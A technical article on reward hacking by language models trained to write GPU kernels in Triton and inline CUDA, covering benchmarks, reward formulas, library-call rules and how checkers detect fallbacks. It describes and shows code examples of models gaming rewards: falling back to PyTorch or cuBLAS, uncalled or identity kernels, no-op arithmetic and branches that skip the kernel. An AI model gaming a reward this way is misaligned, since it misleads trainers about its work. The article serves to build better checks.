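# Reward hacking in inline CUDA extensions and in Triton kernels: how the kernel language limits the checks

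## How a generated GPU kernel is written, run and rewarded

A GPU kernel is a function that a graphics processor runs in parallel, with thousands of threads executing the same code on different parts of the data. Nearly all of a neural network's computing time goes to kernels, for operations such as matrix products, convolutions and normalisations. Most people who build networks never write a kernel. They work in PyTorch, a Python library whose basic object is the tensor (an array of numbers with any number of dimensions), and PyTorch picks a ready-made kernel for each operation they call. The kernels for the heaviest operations come from cuBLAS (matrix products) and cuDNN (neural-network routines such as convolution), two libraries that NVIDIA tunes for its own chips.

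Writing a faster kernel by hand can take an expert weeks, so several research groups have trained language models to do it by reinforcement learning. The model writes many attempts, a program scores each one, and training makes the high-scoring kinds of attempt more likely. The score is the reward, and reward hacking means earning it without doing the intended work. The simplest hack in kernel writing is the fallback, where the model leaves the operation it had to rewrite to PyTorch or a vendor library. How easily a check can catch this depends largely on the kernel's language. Triton is a GPU language with Python syntax. CUDA C++ is NVIDIA's own GPU language, and models often submit it as an inline extension, which is C++ and CUDA code that sits as text in a Python file until PyTorch compiles it at run time.

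### The task

The usual task format comes from *KernelBench*, a benchmark of 250 tasks from the Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab. A hundred tasks are single operators, a hundred are short chains of operators (such as a convolution followed by a bias and an activation), and fifty are whole network architectures. All of them cover only the forward pass. Each task is a short Python file, called the reference, with a class named Model whose forward method computes something with ordinary PyTorch calls. The file also has two helper functions. get_inputs() makes random tensors for the forward method, and get_init_inputs() makes the constructor's arguments. The language model reads the reference and returns a submission, a complete Python file with a class named ModelNew that takes the same inputs and must produce the same outputs faster.

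The lab left the choice of kernel language, libraries and optimisations open. ModelNew is ordinary Python, and the format itself does not require its forward method to launch a new kernel.

The running example is to multiply two 4096 by 4096 matrices and apply ReLU, which replaces every negative entry of the product with zero. The matrices are in BF16, a 16-bit number format with a little over two decimal digits of precision.

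```python
class Model(torch.nn.Module):
    def forward(self, A, B):
        return torch.relu(torch.matmul(A, B))

def get_inputs():
    A = torch.randn(4096, 4096, device="cuda", dtype=torch.bfloat16)
    B = torch.randn(4096, 4096, device="cuda", dtype=torch.bfloat16)
    return [A, B]

def get_init_inputs():
    return []
```

*KernelBench v0.1*, the Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab's revision of the benchmark, calculates the minimum time for the product alone on an H100, one of NVIDIA's data-centre GPUs. The product takes 2 × 4096³, or about 137 billion, floating-point operations. The chip's matrix units can perform at most about 990 trillion a second, so the product needs at least 0.138 ms. Reading A and B once and writing C once moves a total of about 96 MB through the GPU's memory, which takes only 0.029 ms, so arithmetic limits the speed.

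The ReLU adds almost no arithmetic, but running it as a separate kernel adds about 67 MB of memory traffic, because the GPU writes out the matrix product and reads it back before writing the final result. This takes about 0.02 ms at the H100's memory speed. A fused kernel avoids the extra traffic by applying the ReLU before it writes anything. So if the library's matrix product already ran at the chip's limit, a perfect fused kernel would be about 1.14 times as fast as the reference. Real libraries fall somewhat short of that limit, so the possible speedup is slightly larger, but still small.

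### The reward

The harness, the program that evaluates submissions, first checks correctness. It draws random inputs, runs Model and ModelNew on them and compares the outputs. The original KernelBench does this five times with fixed shapes, and a submission passes if all five outputs agree within an absolute and relative tolerance of 0.01. The lab chose a generous tolerance so that submissions could change the precision or the algorithm. In BF16, however, neighbouring numbers lie 0.4 to 0.8 per cent apart, so two correct kernels that round differently in the last place can differ by most of this tolerance.

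For submissions that pass, the harness then measures the speedup, the reference's running time divided by the submission's. A training reward has to fold the two results into one number. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *DR. KERNEL*, use a form that is typical of this work:

R = C + C × min(T_reference / T_submission, 3)

Here C is 1 for a correct submission and 0 for a wrong one. The cap at 3 prevents an abnormal timing from producing a very large reward. Liu and colleagues add that current models rarely exceed a threefold speedup anyway.

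A fallback submission that copies the reference is correct and takes the same time, so it earns 1 + 1 = 2 under the formula. A wrong kernel earns nothing, and an honest kernel that passes but runs at a tenth of the library's speed earns 1.1. Liu and colleagues name copying the reference as an easy way to collect reward without learning to write kernels. If an honest attempt passes with probability p and has speedup s when it passes, its expected reward is p(1 + s), with s capped at 3. A model whose honest kernels pass less than half the time therefore cannot do better than the fallback, however fast those kernels are. In the running example, where a perfect fused kernel might reach a speedup of 1.14, the model would have to get that kernel right 93 per cent of the time to match the fallback.

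Liu and colleagues use a learning rule that compares each attempt's score with the average of the other attempts at the same task. If seven of eight attempts fail and the eighth copies the reference, then in a single turn the copy scores 2 above the average of the other attempts, and each failure scores about 0.3 below. Training therefore pushes the model towards copying, most strongly on the tasks it usually fails, where it most needs to learn.

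Some kernels written without reward hacking have been much slower than PyTorch. *The AI CUDA Engineer*, Sakana AI's public archive of generated kernels, includes a matrix product with a small output and a very long inner dimension (256 by 131,072 times 131,072 by 256). The fastest kernel listed for it takes 5.11 ms and reaches 0.07 times the speed of plain PyTorch, and the twentieth reaches 0.06. Under the reward above, all twenty would get a reward of about 1.07, roughly half the reward for a single call to torch.matmul. The shape is awkward for a simple kernel, and these kernels date from early 2025. Later models do better, but there is still an incentive to call PyTorch instead of writing a kernel. On KernelBench's short chains of operators, where fusion leaves more room for speedup than in a single matrix product, Liu and colleagues found that 28.6 per cent of GPT-5's kernels were correct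 and at least 1.2 times as fast as the reference, against 31.6 per cent for their own trained model.

Calling PyTorch or cuBLAS instead of writing CUDA is first on the Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab's list of common reward hacks. Whether a harness can detect the call depends on where it sits in the submission, and explaining this requires following each language from source text to GPU.

### From Triton source to the GPU

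A GPU program consists of device code, which runs on the GPU, and host code, which runs on the CPU. A kernel is device code. The host code allocates memory for the result, decides how many copies of the kernel to start, and launches them. An honest Triton submission for the running example uses Python syntax for both.

```python
import torch, triton
import triton.language as tl

@triton.jit                                   # device code
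def matmul_relu_kernel(a_ptr, b_ptr, c_ptr, N,
                       BM: tl.constexpr, BN: tl.constexpr, BK: tl.constexpr):
    rows = tl.program_id(0) * BM + tl.arange(0, BM)
    cols = tl.program_id(1) * BN + tl.arange(0, BN)
    ks = tl.arange(0, BK)
    acc = tl.zeros((BM, BN), dtype=tl.float32)
    for k in range(0, N, BK):
        a = tl.load(a_ptr + rows[:, None] * N + (k + ks)[None, :])
        b = tl.load(b_ptr + (k + ks)[:, None] * N + cols[None, :])
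        acc += tl.dot(a, b)
    acc = tl.maximum(acc, 0.0)                # the ReLU, fused
    tl.store(c_ptr + rows[:, None] * N + cols[None, :], acc.to(tl.bfloat16))

class ModelNew(torch.nn.Module):              # host code, in Python
    def forward(self, A, B):
        N = A.shape[0]
        C = torch.empty_like(A)
        grid = (N // 128, N // 128)
        matmul_relu_kernel[grid](A, B, C, N, BM=128, BN=128, BK=32)
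        return C
```

The grid has 32 by 32 positions, so the launch starts 1,024 instances of the kernel. Each instance computes one 128 by 128 tile of C. It covers the inner dimension in 128 steps of 32, and at each step it loads a strip of A and a strip of B and adds their product to a running sum. Triton's built-in function tl.dot multiplies two tiles, and the compiler turns it into instructions for the GPU's matrix units.

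When the harness imports this file, the decorator @triton.jit only wraps the function in an object that keeps its source. No GPU code exists yet. The forward method then runs as ordinary Python until it reaches the launch, the line with the grid in square brackets. There, Triton's runtime searches its cache for a version of the kernel that matches the argument types and the values of the constants (BM, BN, BK). On the first call there is none, so the runtime compiles one. The "jit" in the decorator stands for this just-in-time compilation.

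A post by PyTorch's developers traces how Triton compiles a small vector-addition kernel. The compiler walks the syntax tree of the decorated function and translates it into Triton-IR, a machine-independent intermediate language. It optimises the Triton-IR and lowers it to a GPU-specific form, which sets how the threads divide up each tile. The kernel then passes through LLVM-IR, the intermediate language of a widely used compiler toolkit, and PTX, NVIDIA's portable assembly language, before becoming a binary for the specific GPU, which the runtime loads and launches. The launched kernel object stores the text of every stage, and the post's example writes these texts to files.

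Much of this machinery is written in Python. According to Leon's (2025) guide to Triton's source code, a single Python file handles the compilation cache, communication with the GPU driver and kernel scheduling. A harness can hook into that file to record which kernels actually ran. Liu and colleagues say they trained on Triton partly because it makes such execution-based safeguards easier.

### From an inline CUDA extension to the GPU

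The same task in CUDA looks like this, in about the simplest honest version that works.

```python
import torch
from torch.utils.cpp_extension import load_inline

cuda_src = r"""
#include <cuda_bf16.h>

// device code
__global__ void matmul_relu_kernel(const __nv_bfloat16* A,
        const __nv_bfloat16* B, __nv_bfloat16* C, int N) {
    int row = blockIdx.y * blockDim.y + threadIdx.y;
    int col = blockIdx.x * blockDim.x + threadIdx.x;
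    if (row >= N || col >= N) return;
    float acc = 0.0f;
    for (int k = 0; k < N; ++k)
        acc += __bfloat162float(A[row * N + k])
             * __bfloat162float(B[k * N + col]);
    C[row * N + col] = __float2bfloat16(fmaxf(acc, 0.0f));
}

// host code, in C++
torch::Tensor matmul_relu(torch::Tensor A, torch::Tensor B) {
    int N = A.size(0);
    auto C = torch::empty_like(A);
    dim3 threads(16, 16), blocks((N + 15) / 16, (N + 15) / 16);
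    matmul_relu_kernel<<<blocks, threads>>>(
        (const __nv_bfloat16*)A.data_ptr(),
        (const __nv_bfloat16*)B.data_ptr(),
        (__nv_bfloat16*)C.data_ptr(), N);
    return C;
}
"""
cpp_src = "torch::Tensor matmul_relu(torch::Tensor A, torch::Tensor B);"

ext = load_inline(name="matmul_relu_ext", cpp_sources=cpp_src,
                  cuda_sources=cuda_src, functions=["matmul_relu"])

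class ModelNew(torch.nn.Module):              # host code, in Python
    def forward(self, A, B):
        return ext.matmul_relu(A, B)
```

Here every thread computes one entry of C with a plain loop. The kernel doesn't use the matrix units, so it would run many times slower than cuBLAS and earn a reward a little above 1. A faster version would work in tiles, as the Triton kernel does, and would need several times as much code.

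PyTorch's *torch.utils.cpp_extension* documentation describes how the function load_inline builds an extension. The function writes the C++ strings to a .cpp file and the CUDA strings to a .cu file, with the standard headers at the top of each. The system's C++ compiler compiles the .cpp file, and nvcc, NVIDIA's compiler, compiles the .cu file. The build then links the two results into one dynamic library, which Python loads into its own running process as a module. For each name in the functions list, load_inline also generates a binding, which is code that lets Python call the C++ function of that name and get the result back.

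Kernels get no binding, so to run one from Python, the author has to write a C++ function that launches it. Every inline CUDA submission of this kind therefore contains C++ host code. In the example, this function is `matmul_relu`, and it sits next to the kernel in the `cuda_src` string. This is normal, because only nvcc can compile the triple angle brackets of a launch, but it means that "the CUDA source" contains both GPU and CPU code. From the same file, nvcc compiles the function marked `__global__` for the GPU and `matmul_relu` for the CPU.

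All this happens while Python is importing the file. By the time the harness calls forward, the C++ has been compiled to machine code, and Python can access it only as a module with one callable name. The headers that load_inline adds declare PyTorch's C++ operators, so matmul_relu can allocate its output with torch::empty_like, and it could call PyTorch's matrix product just as easily. PyTorch's own example for load_inline adds the sines of two tensors using only these operators, without defining a kernel. This is a proper use of load_inline, but it would be a fallback if the task asked for a new kernel.

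### Where a submission can hand the work back

Laid side by side, the two submissions have the following layers.

| Layer | Triton | Inline CUDA | Can it call PyTorch's operators? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Python host code | forward method, launch | forward method, call to the binding | Yes |
| C++ host code from the model | None | Function that allocates and launches | Yes |
| Device code | @triton.jit function | `__global__` function | No |

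The last row holds for both languages. A call to `torch.matmul` inside a `@triton.jit` function does not compile, because Triton's compiler has nothing to translate it into. A `__global__` function cannot call PyTorch's C++ operators or the ordinary cuBLAS interface, because both must be called from the CPU. Device code can still fail to do its job in other ways, such as doing nothing at all, but a submission can pass the matrix product to PyTorch or cuBLAS only from host code.

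In a Triton submission, the model writes the host code in Python. Triton also has compiled parts, but the model does not write them. An inline CUDA submission has Python host code too, and the model can fall back there as it could with Triton, for instance by calling torch.matmul in forward and leaving the extension unused. It also has a second layer of host code, in C++, which can call the same operators. The exploit surface of inline CUDA, the set of places where a submission can gain reward without the intended work, therefore contains that of Triton and adds to it. This comparison is fair only if the harness keeps Triton submissions to Triton, because a file with Triton kernels can also call load_inline and so gain the C++ layer.

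### From torch.matmul down to cuBLAS

PyTorch's design determines what C++ code can call and how visible those calls are. Almost everything a model could call from Python is also available in C++. The Python interface sits on top of ATen, a C++ library that PyTorch's *ATen* page describes as the foundation of everything else in PyTorch; the sample code there calls at::matmul directly from C++. PyTorch counts over 3,500 built-in operators, including variants. The Python and C++ interfaces match because, as PyTorch's *Tensor Basics* page explains, the build generates both from the same declarations. These are kept in one central file, native_functions.yaml. Red Hat (2026), an introduction to ATen, gives the example of ReLU, whose single entry in that file produces the Python function torch.relu, the C++ function at::relu, the tensor method of the same name and the entries that connect them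 to the code for each kind of hardware.

PyTorch's dispatcher selects the code that runs when an operator is called. For each operator, it keeps a table of function pointers, one for each dispatch key. Some keys stand for hardware (CPU, CUDA), others for services such as autograd, which records what PyTorch will later need to compute gradients. *Let's talk about the PyTorch dispatcher* (ezyang, 2020) compares these tables to the virtual tables C++ uses to pick an object's method, except that the dispatcher considers all the arguments and the current thread's state, while C++ considers only one object.

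The rule for choosing an entry is short. As given by Orenstein (2026), in *How Does the Dispatcher Work?*, it reads:

active keys = (keys of the input tensors ∪ keys the thread includes) − keys the thread excludes

The dispatcher runs the entry for the highest-ranking active key. With two ordinary GPU tensors, the active keys are essentially autograd and CUDA, and autograd ranks higher. The autograd code does its bookkeeping, puts its own key on the excluded list to prevent an endless loop, and calls the operator again. CUDA is now the highest key left, so the dispatcher runs the GPU code. The same dispatch mechanism lets PyTorch or a user add a handler that intercepts each operator call before it reaches the GPU code, which is useful for finding out what a submission is calling.

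Red Hat traces a call like the reference's torch.matmul(A, B) using simplified names. An answer on PyTorch's forum, *How at::mm works?*, gives the real names for the GPU part.

1. Python evaluates torch.matmul(A, B) and enters the generated C++ binding.
2. The binding calls at::matmul. For two plain matrices, at::matmul passes the work to a narrower operator, at::mm.
3. The dispatcher looks up mm, runs the autograd entry, and on the second pass runs the CUDA entry.
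4. ATen's CUDA code, in the functions mm_out_cuda and addmm_out_cuda, prepares the arguments.
5. This code calls the matrix-product routine in cuBLAS, PyTorch's default library for such operations on NVIDIA GPUs (a user can switch to its relative cuBLASLt).
6. cuBLAS selects one of its own kernels and launches it on the GPU.

The torch.relu call that follows also goes through the dispatcher, but it runs one of ATen's own kernels. A convolution goes through the dispatcher too and typically runs a cuDNN kernel.

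A fallback can enter this path at different steps. A call from Python passes through every step. C++ host code that calls at::matmul enters at step 2, so it skips Python but still goes through the dispatcher. C++ host code that calls cuBLAS directly enters at step 5, below the dispatcher, and its only traces are the call into the library and the kernel on the GPU.

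## Deciding which library calls the model may use

In the running example, a submission could do the whole task with one call to cuBLASLt. The library lets the caller add an epilogue, a small operation such as a bias or a ReLU that its kernel applies to the product before writing it to memory. With a ReLU epilogue, the submission could come close to the 1.14-fold speedup of a perfect fused kernel, but the model would have written only C++ host code and no device code.

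Whether this is a reward hack depends on the purpose of the task. An experienced engineer might well submit the same thing if the goal were fast code, but if the goal is to teach the model to write kernels, the model has avoided the work it was meant to learn. The code alone can't settle the question, so whoever builds the reward has to decide which library calls are allowed before building a check, or the rule will end up being whatever the check happens to detect.

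### The published rules

The Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab has both allowed and disallowed such library calls. A harness that follows the lab's open KernelBench format would accept the cuBLASLt submission, but one that follows the list of reward hacks in KernelBench v0.1 would reject it.

*KernelZero* (Ke, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) has the strictest rule. Its CUDA prompt reads, "DO NOT use cuBLAS or cuDNN library calls to implement any operator". The prompt also bans everything in torch.nn.functional, the forward method of any submodule, and every function in the torch namespace except those that allocate or initialise tensors. A submodule is a ready-made layer, such as torch.nn.Linear, that also stores its weights. The model may pass self.linear.weight to its own kernel but may not run self.linear(x). For Triton, *KernelZero* requires `@triton.jit` kernels to do the target computation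 and allows PyTorch to be used only to construct the module and allocate tensors.

*CUDA Agent* (Dai, Wu and colleagues, 2026) sets a separate rule for each library. Its agent, from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, works in a shell over many turns and starts from an instruction file, SKILL.md, which contains the rules. In the Python model file, the rule is "Only tensor creation and your custom ops allowed". In C++, the agent may write its own kernels, and it may call cuBLAS only for matrix multiplication (GEMM). cuDNN is "MANDATORY" for convolutions. SKILL.md bans all other third-party libraries and all of PyTorch's C++ operators except torch::empty_like, which the agent may use to allocate memory.

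SKILL.md also puts each kind of code in its own type of file, since the agent writes several files instead of one inline string. Files ending in .cu hold the kernels and their launch functions, which take plain memory pointers and do not depend on PyTorch. Ordinary .cpp files hold the cuBLAS and cuDNN calls, and files ending in _binding.cpp handle PyTorch's tensors. This layout helps a checker because only the short binding files need to include PyTorch's headers.

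In *GPU Forecasters*, Khan, Chen and colleagues (2026) search for fast kernels and train a model to predict their speed, so they have less reason to insist on handwritten code. Their Triton prompt lets the model that writes the kernels leave some operations to PyTorch, but it must "implement at least part of the operations in a kernel". For the running example, a submission could call torch.matmul, which PyTorch sends to cuBLAS, and contain Triton code only for the ReLU.

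In *StitchCUDA*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) train their model to use cuBLAS epilogues, which they list beside kernel fusion as an advanced technique. One step in their example plan replaces the matrix products of three layers with cuBLASLt calls that have epilogues. They still treat copying the PyTorch code as reward hacking.

Applied to the running example, these rules give different verdicts on the same code.

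| Submission | Ke and colleagues | Dai and colleagues | Li and colleagues | Khan and colleagues (Triton) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| torch.matmul and torch.relu | Forbidden | Forbidden | Hack | Forbidden |
| torch.matmul, own ReLU kernel | Forbidden | Forbidden | Discouraged | Allowed |
| cuBLAS from C++, own ReLU kernel | Forbidden | Allowed | Probably allowed | Not a Triton submission |
| cuBLASLt with ReLU epilogue | Forbidden | Probably allowed | Encouraged | Not a Triton submission |
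| Own fused kernel | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |

### Why the choice is harder for CUDA

A strict rule for Triton can be as short as "all tensor computation happens inside `@triton.jit` functions." The honest Triton submission for the running example already follows this rule. Khan and colleagues chose a looser rule, though Triton did not require it.

CUDA programmers normally call vendor libraries from C++ host code. Banning these libraries therefore excludes ordinary CUDA practice, but allowing them lets the model call the same library routine that a fallback would use. Dai and colleagues allow direct cuBLAS calls but forbid torch.matmul, although both can launch the same GPU kernel. The distinction is partly justified, because a model that calls cuBLAS itself has to handle memory layouts and can choose an epilogue. The model learns to write better host code this way, but it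 learns nothing about writing a matrix-product kernel.

### Useful code or practice at writing kernels

The case for allowing library calls is that the libraries are very fast. Khan and colleagues tell their speed-predicting model that custom kernels rarely beat cuBLAS or cuDNN on standard matrix products and convolutions. A kernel-writing model barred from calling these libraries spends much of its training writing slower versions of code that already exists.

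In one example from Dai and colleagues, an agent used library calls to speed up a block of ResNet, an image-recognition network. The block contains convolutions, normalisations, a ReLU and an addition. The agent folded each normalisation into the weights of the convolution before it, which removes a step, and used a cuDNN routine that does a convolution, its bias and a ReLU in one kernel. The only GPU kernel it wrote itself adds two tensors and applies the final ReLU. The result ran 3.59 times as fast as the output of torch.compile, PyTorch's own optimising compiler. This code would be useful to an engineer, although nearly all its arithmetic runs in cuDNN.

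Ke and colleagues' results give some idea of how much a ban on library calls affects performance. On KernelBench's short chains of operators, 69.6 per cent of their model's single CUDA attempts were correct, but only 2.4 per cent were both correct and faster than PyTorch. With ten attempts per task, the model beat PyTorch on 12 per cent of the tasks. Ke and colleagues point out that many of these tasks contain matrix products or convolutions, for which the reference calls cuBLAS or cuDNN. In Triton, 65.4 per cent of single attempts beat PyTorch. The ban alone can't explain the gap between CUDA and Triton, because the Triton kernels also had to do the computation themselves. Much of the gap probably comes from Triton's compiler, which handles tiling details that a CUDA author has to write by hand.

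The case against allowing library calls is strongest for tasks with a single operator. If the task is one matrix product, a cuBLAS call solves all of it, and a model rewarded for that call has no incentive to learn tiling. Only 3.4 per cent of the tasks in Dai and colleagues' training set consist of a single PyTorch operator, and almost 84 per cent combine two, so a library call usually leaves something for the model to fuse or simplify. The running example is an exception, because one cuBLASLt call computes both of its operators.

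The largest gains don't need a library either. In another task from Dai and colleagues, the reference builds a full diagonal matrix and multiplies a second matrix by it. This only scales each row by one number, so the agent wrote a short kernel to do that. The kernel ran 73 times as fast as torch.compile's version, and it would pass every rule in the table.

Results obtained under different library rules are not comparable, even on the same benchmark. Dai and colleagues report that their agent beat plain PyTorch on all of KernelBench's short chains of operators, while Ke and colleagues report 12 per cent. But Dai's model has 230 billion parameters and up to 200 turns per task, while Ke's has 7 billion parameters and a single turn per attempt, so these figures don't show how much of the difference comes from the library rule.

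The reward should also fit the rule on library calls. Dai and colleagues give −1 for a wrong submission, 1 for a correct one, 2 if it is also more than 5 per cent faster than plain PyTorch, and 3 if it beats torch.compile by that margin as well. A submission that uses a permitted cuBLAS call and only matches PyTorch's speed therefore gets 1, and the model has to add something of its own to get more.

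Ke and colleagues ban library calls but do not require the model's kernels to be faster than the libraries. A correct kernel gets a reward of 1, plus up to 0.1 for its speed relative to the other correct attempts at the same task. The bonus applies only if at least half the attempts are correct. This is fair to kernels that follow the ban and are slower than cuBLAS, but it depends heavily on the ban being effective. Suppose all five attempts at a task are correct, and one is a hidden cuBLAS call that is far faster than the rest. It gets 1.1 and the others get about 1. The learning rule subtracts the group's average and divides by its standard deviation, so the library call scores roughly +2 and each of the others −0.5. Training therefore pushes the model strongly towards the forbidden call, even though the bonus is small.

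### What each rule requires of a checker

If the rule bans every library, the checker has to establish that no forbidden call occurs in Python, in C++ or directly to a library. It can reject a submission for running a cuBLAS or cuDNN kernel on the GPU, whatever that kernel computes. However, a list of forbidden names is never complete. The prompt used by Ke and colleagues names cuBLAS and cuDNN but not CUTLASS, NVIDIA's collection of C++ templates for matrix products. CUTLASS code compiles into the submission's own kernels, so there is no library call to find at run time. The same prompt requires the model to implement all operators itself, which suggests that CUTLASS is forbidden too. Li and colleagues, by contrast, supply a CUTLASS tutorial to the agents that plan and review the code. A rule for CUDA should therefore specify whether CUTLASS is allowed.

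With **a list of permitted routines**, any call not on the list fails, even one to a library nobody thought of. But the checker has to recognise more functions. The ResNet example uses about twenty different cuDNN functions, of which only two perform a convolution, while the rest describe tensors, choose an algorithm or reserve memory. One of those two also applies the bias and the ReLU. Dai and colleagues present this call as a good optimisation, although SKILL.md allows cuDNN only for convolutions. Listing routines by name, with the epilogues they may have, is safer than listing purposes. Even then, the model can use a permitted routine for a different operation. Summing the rows of a matrix is the same as multiplying it by a vector of ones, so a model allowed to use cuBLAS for matrix products can also use it for sums.

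The checker must also detect how the submission calls the library, because Dai and colleagues allow a direct cuBLAS call but forbid torch.matmul. The GPU kernel's name doesn't show which was used, but only torch.matmul goes through PyTorch's dispatcher. SKILL.md requires cuDNN for convolutions, so a checker that enforced it strictly would reject the handwritten convolutions that Ke and colleagues ask for.

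**A required share of the work.** This rule needs a unit for measuring the share. In the running example, a submission that uses a library for the product and its own kernel for the ReLU has written one of the two operators. That kernel takes about 13 per cent of the running time, at the minimum times calculated earlier, and does about 0.01 per cent of the arithmetic. The submission meets Khan and colleagues' condition, "at least part of the operations", by all three measures.

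Li and colleagues grade the share instead of setting a minimum. They observed that a model could earn a substantial reward by replacing only a trivial operator, such as a single ReLU in a whole network. A language model therefore scores each submission from 1 to 5 on four criteria: avoidance of reward hacking, CUDA engineering, the range of operators covered, and compliance with the instructions. With s for the speedup, the reward for a correct submission is

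R = min((s + 0.3) × (1 + λr), R_max)

where r is the total score rescaled to lie between −0.5 and 0.5, λ sets its weight and R_max is a cap. A drop from 5 to 1 on operator coverage lowers r by 0.25, so a submission that leaves most of the work to PyTorch earns less but still earns something. A separate flag for serious hacking sets the reward to zero. This handles borderline cases more gently than a ban, but any mistake the judging model makes goes straight into the reward.

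### Calls that every rule must admit

An honest submission also calls PyTorch, and a rule that forgets this rejects everything. SKILL.md tells the agent never to use `torch::*` in its C++ files, but the example binding in the same file uses torch::Tensor and torch::empty_like. A checker that applied the sentence literally would fail the example. Any workable rule has to admit at least the following:

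- Allocation of outputs and scratch memory. Setting memory to zero belongs here too, because some kernels have many threads add to the same output. PyTorch does this with a small kernel of its own, so even an honest submission can leave a PyTorch kernel in a record of what ran on the GPU.
- Queries about a tensor's shape, data type, device and memory address, and checks that the inputs have the expected form.
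- Access to the current stream, the queue in which PyTorch places its GPU work. The example binding in SKILL.md launches its kernel there, which keeps it in order with everything else.
- Layers such as torch.nn.Linear as containers for weights, provided that the submission does not run them.

If the rule permits cuBLAS or cuDNN, it must also permit their setup functions.

Some calls are harder to classify. PyTorch's contiguous method copies a tensor's data unless the tensor is already in the standard memory layout. The ResNet example's forward method is also hard to classify, because it calls torch.rsqrt and multiplies tensors in Python to fold the normalisations into the weights. SKILL.md forbids this, but the runtime guard of Dai and colleagues covers only torch.nn.functional. Rescaling the weights for the second convolution takes about 37,000 multiplications, compared with 37 billion operations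 for the convolution itself. A task author could reasonably allow such arithmetic on weights and forbid it on the inputs, or require a kernel for both. Either way, the prompt and the checker need the same rule, because training rewards whatever the checker lets through.

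## Shortcuts in Triton submissions

Some early rewards for Triton checked very little of the model's code. In *AutoTriton*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained an 8-billion-parameter model with a reward of 1 for code that passed both the output tests and a simple syntax check, and 0 otherwise. The syntax check was meant to stop the model from submitting plain PyTorch. It essentially looked for a function marked `@triton.jit`, which a model can include without doing the task in Triton.

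*Fine-Tuning GPT-5 for GPU Kernel Generation* (Tehrani, Emara and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed list of these shortcuts. The team trained GPT-5 to write Triton at the company Makora, and they describe six types of hack but not how common each one is. Some are obvious, while others look much like legitimate code.

### No kernel, or one that the submission never calls

The crudest shortcut is a file with no kernel. *TritonRL* (Woo, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) includes an example for average pooling. The file imports Triton, contains a comment that a custom kernel "would be needed (not provided here)", and returns the result of PyTorch's own pooling function. Tehrani and colleagues call this a "baseline kernel", and their example runs PyTorch's built-in LSTM, a recurrent network layer.

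Li, Wang and colleagues counted the outputs without the `@triton.jit` decorator at several stages of training. They used the 166 tasks of TritonBench-T and the 100 single-operator tasks of KernelBench Level 1.

| Model | TritonBench-T | KernelBench Level 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 66 | 10 |
| After supervised training on example kernels | 4 | 4 |
| After reinforcement learning, output tests only | 18 | 25 |
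| After reinforcement learning, output tests and syntax check | 5 | 6 |

Supervised training had nearly removed the problem, but reinforcement learning that rewarded only correct outputs brought it back. With the syntax check, the counts stayed close to those of the supervised model. However, the counts only reflect whether the decorator is present, and a model can add a decorated function without using it.

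Some submissions define a Triton kernel but never call it, which Tehrani and colleagues call a "forgotten kernel". Li, Wang and colleagues give an example in which the task is a convolution followed by a ReLU and a bias. The submission defines a Triton kernel for the last two steps, but its forward method computes all three in PyTorch. When Li, Wang and colleagues skipped the supervised stage and went straight to reinforcement learning, most outputs took this form. The reward still rose during training, so from the reward curve alone, the model would have appeared to be learning Triton.

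### Kernels that run but contribute nothing

If a harness requires the submission to launch its kernel, the model can still do the work in PyTorch and pass the result through a kernel that changes nothing. Tehrani and colleagues describe an "identity kernel" in Triton that copies the output of a recurrent layer run by PyTorch. In the running example, copying the finished matrix would add about 0.02 ms and reduce the speedup from 1 to about 0.89. Under the reward of Liu and colleagues, the submission would still earn 1.89, far more than a kernel that did the computation itself at a tenth of the library's speed.

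*iCoder-27B* (2026) describes the same behaviour in a newer and larger model. In the first version of its training, a submission needed correct outputs and a Triton kernel somewhere in the file. Some submissions included a nominal Triton wrapper but left the computation to the framework, and others launched a kernel that copied its input. The developers then set the reward for any detected exploit to zero, below the 0.05 for code that fails to compile. They rejected a smaller penalty because training would still have favoured a hack that scored above failed attempts at the same task.

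A "no-op kernel" does arithmetic that leaves the values unchanged. The example from Tehrani and colleagues adds a tensor of zeros and later multiplies by a tensor of ones. A check that looks only for plain copying would miss it.

Sometimes the model skips the PyTorch computation as well. One submission in Woo and colleagues' collection is supposed to do group normalisation, which shifts and scales each group of values to mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Its kernel loads each value, squares it, ignores the square and stores the original value. The output test may miss this if the inputs come from a standard normal distribution, as they do in the running example. In a group of 500,000 such values, the mean and standard deviation are within about 0.001 of their targets, so an unchanged copy can pass at a tolerance of 0.01.

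In another type, "unused output", a kernel does real arithmetic on real data, but nothing it computes reaches the returned result. In the example from Tehrani and colleagues, PyTorch runs an LSTM and a Triton kernel applies a final linear layer to its output, but the forward method returns the LSTM's internal state instead. A reference program can contain the same kind of dead code, which a faithful rewrite would reproduce, so a checker has to look at the reference before calling this a hack.

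### Branches that avoid the kernel

A submission can also contain a complete, working kernel but include a condition that keeps it from running. Tehrani and colleagues call this a "ghost optimization". Their example tests whether an extension object is missing. This is always true, so the code always returns PyTorch's attention instead of the Triton version in the other branch.

A shortcut can be unintentional. Woo and colleagues print a submission for a three-dimensional convolution that leaves the convolution to PyTorch and uses a Triton kernel to add the bias. The kernel runs only if the layer has a bias, which it doesn't by default. If the task turned the bias on, the result would be wrong, because PyTorch's layer already adds the bias and the kernel would add it again.

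In a case from Liu and colleagues, a submission for layer normalisation skipped the real computation when the module's self.training flag was true, which inflated its measured speedup. This flag is true on every PyTorch module until the caller switches the module to evaluation mode, so the shortcut depended on how the harness ran the code. The submission also defined a Triton kernel that it never called. Layer normalisation, like group normalisation, barely changes standard normal inputs, which may be why the outputs passed.

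A harness can't forbid the training flag outright, because some legitimate layers need it. Dropout, for example, sets random values to zero in training mode and does nothing in evaluation mode. Liu and colleagues instead time each submission in both modes and record whether a Triton kernel runs.

### A real kernel for the cheap step

The hardest shortcut to classify is a submission whose kernel runs, does useful work and affects the result, while PyTorch does the most compute-intensive part. Here is such a submission for the running example.

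```python
import torch, triton
import triton.language as tl

@triton.jit
def relu_kernel(c_ptr, n, BLOCK: tl.constexpr):
    offs = tl.program_id(0) * BLOCK + tl.arange(0, BLOCK)
    mask = offs < n
    c = tl.load(c_ptr + offs, mask=mask)
    tl.store(c_ptr + offs, tl.maximum(c, 0.0), mask=mask)

class ModelNew(torch.nn.Module):
    def forward(self, A, B):
        C = torch.matmul(A, B)                # the costly step, in cuBLAS
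        n = C.numel()
        relu_kernel[(triton.cdiv(n, 1024),)](C, n, BLOCK=1024)
        return C
```

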